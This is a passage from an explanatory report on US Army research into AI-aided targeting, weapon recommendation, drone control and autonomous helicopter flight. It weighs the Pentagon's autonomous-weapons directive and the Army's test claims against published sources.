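Scharre's reading also fits the current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but does not define "appropriate."

The directive classifies a weapon mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot. ATLAS, as the Army described it, is semi-autonomous. The Army also promised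 that a soldier will pull the trigger, which the directive does not require.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the weapon will attack only within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request an operator's input. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some weapons that select their own targets under an operator's supervision, such as defenses against objects attacking a base or a crewed vehicle. Exempt weapons must still pass legal review and realistic testing, including against an enemy's countermeasures. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

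Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply it because the Pentagon will not discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

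On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth objecting to changes that would compress testing or limit human judgment. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A defense official responded, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." That may describe what the military does, but the directive does not require it. Sen. Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human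 responsibility’* (2026). The 90 days ended in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

### ATLAS with soldiers

The Army showed ATLAS to reporters at Aberdeen in October 2020. The Army had mounted the sensor and a 50mm gun on an experimental armored vehicle and put the crew's controls in a second vehicle for safety. Forty-four soldiers had tried the system since August, mostly on a virtual-reality copy of the controls. None had fired live ammunition, but live firing was due within weeks.

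A video at the event said an operator could engage three targets in the time it now takes to engage one. Officials would not say how much faster the system was than a real crew, and the video's figure matches the goal in the 2019 notice, so it may be that goal rather than a measured result. The figure also does not show which steps would take less time. A machine can turn a turret and set a range faster at little risk, but if the crew also spends less time deciding whether the shape on the screen is an enemy, it is more likely to shoot a friend or a civilian. The Army argued for speed on the grounds that the side that sees the other and fires first usually survives a tank battle. A trial would have to measure wrong shots as well as speed to settle whether ATLAS makes a crew safer overall.

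The Next Generation Combat Vehicle team hoped this kind of software would let one person do the jobs of both commander and gunner. After trying the touchscreen, Breaking Defense's reporter doubted it would, because drones, robots and satellites now send a crew so much information that making sense of it may be a full-time job. The Army was running experiments partly to find out whether one person could do both jobs.

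In November 2022, C5ISR Center engineers and soldiers tested ATLAS on an Abrams at Project Convergence in California. The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* describes mock battles in which lasers simulated gunfire. An opposing force that moves and hides is a much harder test than dummies on a range, but the article gives no detection or error rates. In May 2025, the center still listed aided target recognition among its main areas of work, according to *Delivering war-winning capabilities through Army research, industry collaboration* (Eimers, 2025), which does not mention ATLAS.

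### FIRESTORM chooses a weapon

While ATLAS helps one crew use its own gun, the Armaments Center's FIRESTORM (FIRES Synchronization to Optimize Responses in Multi-Domain Operations) was designed for a commander with many weapons spread over a wide area. It takes in enemy target locations from sensors and other software, a digital map of the terrain, which weapons are available and how close they are, and how many other threats are present. It then recommends a weapon for each target and sends the order when an operator approves. It also tracks assignments so that two units do not fire at the same target, which operators otherwise had to sort out by phone.

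Ketula Patel, the program's manager, said in AFCEA's *Soldiers and Commanders to Assess FIRESTORM AI Technology* (2021) that a tank commander who saw a target would engage it as before. When a platoon had more targets than it could handle, FIRESTORM would find weapons elsewhere to engage some of them. It could also warn the commander of enemies out of sight.

Engineers at Picatinny had worked on FIRESTORM for a couple of years when they showed it to Coffman, the director of the Next Generation Combat Vehicle team, in July 2019. It was not a program of record, and Coffman told C4ISRNET that it "needed a little bit of work." His team provided scientists and money, and in September 2020 FIRESTORM was central to the first Project Convergence.

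### Project Convergence 2020

More than 800 soldiers and civilians took part in that experiment, a five-week exercise at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, followed by demonstrations for senior leaders on 21 and 23 September. The Army set the scenario in 2035. *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* (Lacdan, 2020) describes three phases: satellites found the defenses meant to keep American forces out, aircraft attacked the enemy's long-range weapons, and ground forces then fired on the remaining targets.

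In one engagement, a satellite photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus identified a target. The target appeared on a digital map in the Tactical Assault Kit, the software in which FIRESTORM ran. FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon, operators approved, and the cannon fired at the target 40 kilometers away. Stars and Stripes reported that FIRESTORM also identified the target, but C4ISRNET, in a more detailed account, reported that Prometheus did. C4ISRNET's version fits Patel's description of FIRESTORM as a program that recommends weapons.

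Army officials said the new software had cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET reported that this was the time between a sensor collecting data and a weapon receiving its order, and that it depended on the network's quality and the number of relays. Developers told Fox News that the process took 20 seconds "in some cases." Stars and Stripes reported that a longer stretch, from the satellite spotting an object to soldiers firing the cannon, took less than a minute. AFCEA later gave FIRESTORM's time as 32 seconds, describing it once as the time to relay data and once as the time to make a decision. None of these times includes the shell's flight, and none of the reports explains how the Army arrived at the original 20 minutes.

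The conditions also favored speed. The targets were mock-ups on a test range, and the Army had built a network specially for the event. Coffman said getting data from satellites to weapons had taken weeks of hard coding, and that the network would not be "sufficient to scale." Breaking Defense's *BD Checks Out Army’s Robotic Gun* reported that making the network work at all took a "heroic effort," and that the Army would not test it under electronic attack until the next year. Even so, the demonstrations missed some targets. They showed that the pieces could work together quickly when engineers had prepared them, but a real enemy would jam the radios and set out decoys, and civilians might be nearby.

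Asked about the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, Coffman said the technology to remove the human already existed but the Army would not use it for life-and-death decisions. Gen. Mike Murray, who led Futures Command, said a human would always be involved in a lethal decision. These assurances cover who gives the order, but not how well that person can check the target. An operator in Arizona approving a strike on something a satellite detected has little information beyond the software's output, and officials said Prometheus's accuracy was still improving. In some engagements, operators sent a drone to look first, which helps verify the target but takes time.

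The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that officials still apply Directive 3000.09 to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without a person. That definition would exclude FIRESTORM as the Army ran it, because operators approved its recommendations, but would include a version without the approval step, even if the cannon and its crew were unchanged. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors tightening the existing terms, because people already use them interchangeably.

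### After the first exercise

Gen. Joseph Martin, the Army's vice chief of staff, compared FIRESTORM's importance to that of the wheel, but said the technology at Yuma was not mature enough to start a program. Stars and Stripes reported that soldiers might not train with anything like it for a decade.

In 2020, FIRESTORM used a single "decision node." A decision tree reaches a recommendation through a series of branching choices. For Project Convergence 2021, Patel's team planned to add many more nodes so that the program could account for more factors and the engineers could check whether each recommendation was right. They also planned to connect it to about 20 other systems, including the Air Force's battle management software and an Army air defense workstation. Soldiers would use FIRESTORM for the first time.

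Patel considered better choices as important as speed, since FIRESTORM was supposed to find the best weapon and not just any available one. But the team had no figures for how much the system improved those choices. It planned to run simulations in fiscal year 2022 that would score FIRESTORM's choices across many targets and weapons. The Army does not appear to have published the results. Until someone measures the quality of the recommendations, they could be fast but poor, and a commander with seconds to approve one might not notice.

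It is unclear what became of FIRESTORM after 2021. The Army has since turned to other software for similar work. An early version of the Maven Smart System flew on a drone at Yuma in 2020. The system came out of a Pentagon project to analyze drone video with AI, and CSIS reports that the deputy defense secretary made it a program of record in March 2026. The Army also hired teams led by Anduril and Lockheed Martin to build prototypes for its Next Generation Command and Control program, which began in July 2025. Integration remains difficult, and Army units told CSIS they were still struggling with poorly fitting versions of the Tactical Assault Kit on Android devices. Patel said in 2021 that FIRESTORM's Android version was less mature than its laptop version.

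### Shooting drones from a moving vehicle

The Armaments Center has also recently worked on hitting small drones with a gun on a moving vehicle. A bullet takes time to arrive, so the gun has to point at where the drone will be, while the vehicle bounces and turns. The center's software, Simultaneous Weapon Autonomy Technology for Fire Control, combines data from the vehicle's sensors to keep correcting the aim. It runs on the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, a mount that lets a soldier inside a vehicle operate the gun on its roof.

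The center adapted Gunslinger, fire control software it had developed for a scout helicopter that the Army later canceled, according to Barth (2026) in *Armaments Center's new automated fire control*. The new version had to aim from the ground at targets in the air. The center built it so that other Army systems can use it too.

In April 2026 the team tested it at Aberdeen and destroyed drones from a moving vehicle. The deputy project lead, James Little, called the results promising. The Army has not said how many drones the gun engaged or missed, or how many rounds it fired, so it is too early to tell whether the software saves ammunition. The center expects it to do so once it is mature. Later tests will use faster vehicles and faster drones.

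The Army also has not said which decisions it leaves to the gunner. If the gunner chooses each drone to shoot and the software only aims, the weapon is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. If the software chooses the drones while the gunner watches and can stop it, the weapon is autonomous, but the exemption for defending crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks could apply. Either design might therefore avoid the Pentagon's senior review, but the center would still have to test the weapon under realistic conditions before soldiers used it.

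## Aviation and Missile Center: autonomy for aircraft and AI in engineering

The Army wanted helicopter crews to send drones ahead to find and attack targets, but a crew flying low near an enemy has little attention to spare for steering them. Working on this problem for the Future Vertical Lift team, engineers at DEVCOM's Aviation and Missile Center wrote software that let drones carry out tasks with less supervision. They also wrote an autopilot, Mission Adaptive Autonomy, that could fly the helicopter around hills and obstacles. By late 2026 the Army was buying the drones from companies and the center had developed a launcher for them, but the autopilot was still experimental.

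### One crew, several drones

In manned-unmanned teaming, people in crewed vehicles or aircraft direct uncrewed ones and use their sensor data. In early versions, one pilot controlled one drone by hand. In August 2013 the center began the Supervisory Controller for Optimal Role Allocation for Cueing of Human Operators (SCORCH) project to let one person supervise up to three drones. A mission commander aboard a helicopter gives a task to one or more drones, and the software carries it out and alerts the commander when it reaches an important decision.

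Sixteen Army aviators spent two days trying SCORCH in a simulator at Moffett Field, California. Ficken (2017) reports in *Unmanned aerial system improves situational awareness and mission performance* that they understood the situation and performed missions better without a heavier workload. One aviator described being able to think ahead in quiet moments and assign idle drones to the next phase. Ficken, who worked in the center's public affairs office, gives no figures, and a simulator cannot show how crews would cope in real danger.

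By 2019 the center was also testing software made by others. Under the SUMIT program, three companies could install their products in the center's FORCE simulator, where engineers judged the drones' autonomy, the crew's controls and the decision aids by the same measures. The center did not plan to eliminate any of the companies. *Aviation, Missile Center simulator supports Army readiness* (Bradley, 2019) quotes one of the center's psychologists saying that the Army had to be able to tell whether such tools worked, whoever made them.

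The cross-functional team's priorities included a new scout helicopter and a new assault aircraft. Lewis and Chalk, two leaders of the center's aviation research, wrote in *Science & Technology for Future Vertical Lift* that they wanted crew members to command mixed formations of aircraft. They also wanted drones that could keep working after an enemy cut their radio links.

### Passing control of a drone

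A drone's operator usually sits at a distant ground control station, so a soldier near the target has to tell the operator where to look. The Future Vertical Lift team tried to remove that step with Architecture, Automation, Autonomy and Interfaces (A3I), which it demonstrated at China Lake, California, in August 2019. *Smart sensor network helps redirect missile* (Sheftick, 2019) says the team developed A3I in nine months with Army Special Operations Command, companies and academics, but does not list the Aviation and Missile Center among the developers.

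A3I's Arbitrator interface connected drones, sensors, weather data and image-analysis software on one network. A person with a tablet or in a cockpit could take as much control as the job required, from receiving a drone's sensor data to operating its payload or taking over the whole aircraft.

In the demonstration, a ground sensor detected a possible threat. An operator in the back of a Chinook helicopter took control of a Gray Eagle, a large armed drone. The operator identified the threat as an anti-aircraft missile system and fired a small glide munition. Before the munition landed, the network found a more important target, and a second operator in a command post redirected the munition. Sheftick wrote that it destroyed the second target, but Defense News later reported that the munition was inert. People decided to fire and redirect the munition, while software helped find the targets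 and let one operator take over from another.

C4ISRNET (2019) reported that the Army needed about seven C-17 transport planes to bring the system's command post and ground station to China Lake, and hoped to cut that to two.

### Launched effects and a low-flying Gray Eagle

The center played a clearer role in launched effects, small drones that can scout, jam, relay messages or strike. In March 2020 it led a demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in which a Black Hawk helicopter launched an Altius drone. That August the Army awarded companies $29.75 million for ten projects covering the drones and their mission systems and payloads, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards Air Launched Effects agreements in support of Future Vertical Lift* (2020). The Army described the work as part of the "ecosystem" around its planned scout helicopter.

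A month later, at Project Convergence 2020, the aviation team launched six of these drones, four from the air and two from trucks. Roque's *Unmanned-Unmanned teaming* identifies them as Altius-600s, made by Area-I. They formed a mesh network, relaying each other's messages so that data could travel farther than one radio could send it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* reported that the network reached beyond 50 km, and Brig. Gen. Rugen, the team's leader, told Defense News that the drones had worked at distances of almost 62 km. That range lets a crewed helicopter stay well behind the drones.

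In the first phase of the exercise, a Gray Eagle flew autonomously at 300 feet, instead of its normal 10,000, and hit a target with a Hellfire missile. Flying low lets a drone hide behind terrain, but leaves little room for error.

Rugen said the aircraft automatically avoided enemy weapons, whereas the Gray Eagle at China Lake had only needed to avoid bad weather. He also said that an aircraft or vehicle could take in target data and set its own attack route without the pilot's involvement. According to C4ISRNET, software called Dead Center let a Gray Eagle identify targets on board without sending raw sensor data to a command post, and a person approved each shot.

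The Army set the scenario beforehand, and engineers rewrote algorithms on site during the exercise. Neither Aviation Week nor Defense News explains how the Gray Eagle navigated at 300 feet. It may have sensed the ground and planned a path as it flew, or followed a route that engineers had loaded. A preloaded route would be much less useful in combat, because it could lead the drone into an obstacle missing from the map.

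In another shot, one Gray Eagle sent a target's position to a second without using GPS or a laser to mark the target, but the communication link dropped and the second drone's munition missed. Lewis and Chalk had wanted drones to handle this kind of failure.

Defense News credits the flights to the Future Vertical Lift team and does not specify what the center contributed. General Atomics, which makes the Gray Eagle, had held its own demonstrations for the Army at Yuma with launched effects and a separate control system called Scalable Command and Control, according to GA-ASI (2020).

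### What outlived the scout helicopter

The Army canceled the scout helicopter, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, in February 2024. *Army to fund Black Hawk upgrades using budget from canceled helicopter* (Judson, 2024) reports that the Army had spent at least $2 billion on it and had requested another $5 billion over five years. Army leaders told Congress that the money was not wasted. They planned to reuse the scout's open architecture, a set of common standards that makes new equipment easier to add, in the Black Hawk, the future assault aircraft and an infantry fighting vehicle. They also named launched effects as one of the main benefits. The leaders were defending their own program, but their claim about launched effects has held up fairly well, because these drones never depended on one helicopter.

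The center's main contribution since then is the Launched Effects Dispenser for Ground and Rotorcraft (LEDGR), a launcher designed to fire different drones from helicopters and ground vehicles. The center fired drones from a test stand in 2025 and then demonstrated the launcher on an Apache attack helicopter. In April 2026 the center was fitting it to the Black Hawk, and the Army aimed to field LEDGR by late 2026, according to Skelley (2026) in *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*. The Army holds data rights to LEDGR and can share the technology with several manufacturers.

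The Apache work took less than six months from requirement to demonstration. In June 2026 a Black Hawk crew launched and controlled several medium-range drones over three days in Virginia, after a 13-month integration effort, according to the U.S. Army's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026). That summer, at another Project Convergence exercise, a Black Hawk crew used Anduril's Altius-700 to find a target, pass on data and strike. Cenciotti's *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* (2026) reports that the government designed and owns the first version of this Black Hawk capability, which the center helped develop.

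Companies make the drones themselves. In August 2025, soldiers in Washington state tried three short-range models: AEVEX's Atlas 600, Anduril's Altius 600 and Raytheon's Coyote Block III. In March 2026, the Army chose AEVEX, Griffon and Dragoon to provide the first long-range launched effects (U.S. Army, *Army Accelerates Long Range Launched Effects*, 2026). By May, the Army had delivered AEVEX's Disruptor to its Multi-Domain Command in Europe, which used the drone in an exercise in California (U.S. Army, 2026).

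The Army also promised to equip every division with launched effects by the end of 2026, according to *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach* (Marino, 2026). It does not appear to have announced meeting that goal.

### Software that flies the helicopter

Pilots can supervise drones more easily if they don't also have to watch the terrain. In November 2012, the center's predecessor flew a Black Hawk autonomously over California's Diablo Range, with pilots aboard, while software sensed the terrain and chose the path. *Hierarchal Planning Demonstrated in Autonomous Flight*, by Goerzen, Takahashi and colleagues, describes a later version that divides the work among three programs.

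The pilot enters a destination, and the top-level program, the Risk-Aware Path Planner, plans the whole mission, typically about 30 minutes of flight. Like off-road driving software, it scores each patch of a map and looks for the path with the lowest total, but it uses a stored map. Each score is a risk made up of the time needed to cross the patch, the height of the ground, and any threats the user has marked. The program treats the risks as independent probabilities and combines two risks A and B as A + B − AB, so risks of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. It passes on only the points where the chosen route turns.

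The middle program plans up to three minutes ahead and scans the real terrain with lidar. It makes a new plan every two seconds, and this plan takes priority in avoiding the ground because the stored map may be wrong. The bottom program keeps the helicopter stable and moves its controls.

Goerzen and colleagues ran 21 simulated missions with and without the top program. With it, the helicopter flew 9 percent closer to the ground, and its height above the ground varied 20 percent less. Its minimum clearance over ridges did not change significantly. The missions took 10 percent longer because the helicopter followed lower terrain, a delay a crew might accept to stay hidden.

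In November 2022 the system flew for 97 minutes around Virginia's Shenandoah Valley. On one flight it crossed a ridge at its lowest gap, staying fairly close to its intended height of 80 meters above the ground. The pilot changed the speed setting, shifted the path to the left and chose the landing spot. The helicopter landed itself. But on many of the flights, an incorrect setting made the planner minimize changes in altitude instead of avoiding high ground, and it sometimes steered toward high terrain. The engineers later corrected the setting.

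In May 2025 the center connected the autopilot to an armband that monitors a pilot's vital signs, and tested a scenario in which the pilot is incapacitated and the Black Hawk flies back to base. Col. Justin Highley, who commanded the directorate responsible, said the center wanted to make ordinary helicopters "optionally manned" for very dangerous missions, but that fully automated flight was several years away (Mack, 2025, *Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots*).

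A Black Hawk had already flown with nobody aboard in 2022, using different software called MATRIX. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, had paid the helicopter maker Sikorsky to develop it under the ALIAS program. The two efforts are easy to confuse because Carl Ott, a test pilot for the center, flew the DARPA system in 2018 and said the Army called this kind of automation "Mission Adaptive Autonomy" (DARPA, 2018).

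In March 2026 DARPA's program delivered the H-60Mx, an experimental Black Hawk with MATRIX, to the Army. According to DARPA (2026), DEVCOM owns the aircraft and will add sensors to it and test flights with smaller crews or none. The results will inform a program to develop an autonomy kit for the Army's hundreds of Black Hawks. The U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026) says that MATRIX accepts software from other developers, but does not say whether the kit will use any of the center's own code. The center's autopilot may have one practical advantage because it has flown on a Black Hawk similar to those in the fleet, while the H-60Mx has electronic flight controls instead of the usual mechanical ones.

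The Army is also paying for a commercial alternative. In November 2026, Near Earth Autonomy flew a converted Black Hawk in Tennessee. The helicopter took off and landed by itself, avoided obstacles and followed the terrain at 300 feet. Operators sent it commands from more than 45 nautical miles away. The company is developing the aircraft to carry up to 8,000 pounds of cargo without a crew and plans more flights in 2027, according to Ryan (2026), in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*.

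The center has tested its autopilot in a simulated tiltrotor to help define the sensors and cockpit displays the future assault aircraft would need to fly autonomously at high speed and low altitude. Its director, James Kirsch, said in 2025 that the center would focus on teams of cheap uncrewed aircraft and try to complement work industry was already funding (U.S. Army, 2025).

### A language model for departing experts' knowledge

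In February 2025 the center announced that it was bringing its scattered AI projects under one direction. Seth Farrington, who led the effort, expected AI to speed up engineering and administrative work and eventually to become part of many weapon systems (Skelley, 2025, *Center strategizing artificial intelligence and machine learning*).

The most concrete example was a prototype in the directorate that keeps existing systems ready for use. Engineers there were feeding a large language model reports and other documents written by experts, so that colleagues could ask it questions after the experts left. The model can't recover what an expert never wrote down, and it can give plausible but wrong answers, so engineers would need to check its answers against the documents. Farrington said they had only "started tinkering" with it, and Skelley's article reports no tests of its accuracy.

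The need soon grew, as the center went from 3,338 civil servants to 2,550 during 2025, according to *Year brought personnel challenges, technical milestones* (Skelley, 2025). That review does not mention the AI strategy or the prototype, and the center does not appear to have published any results from either since.
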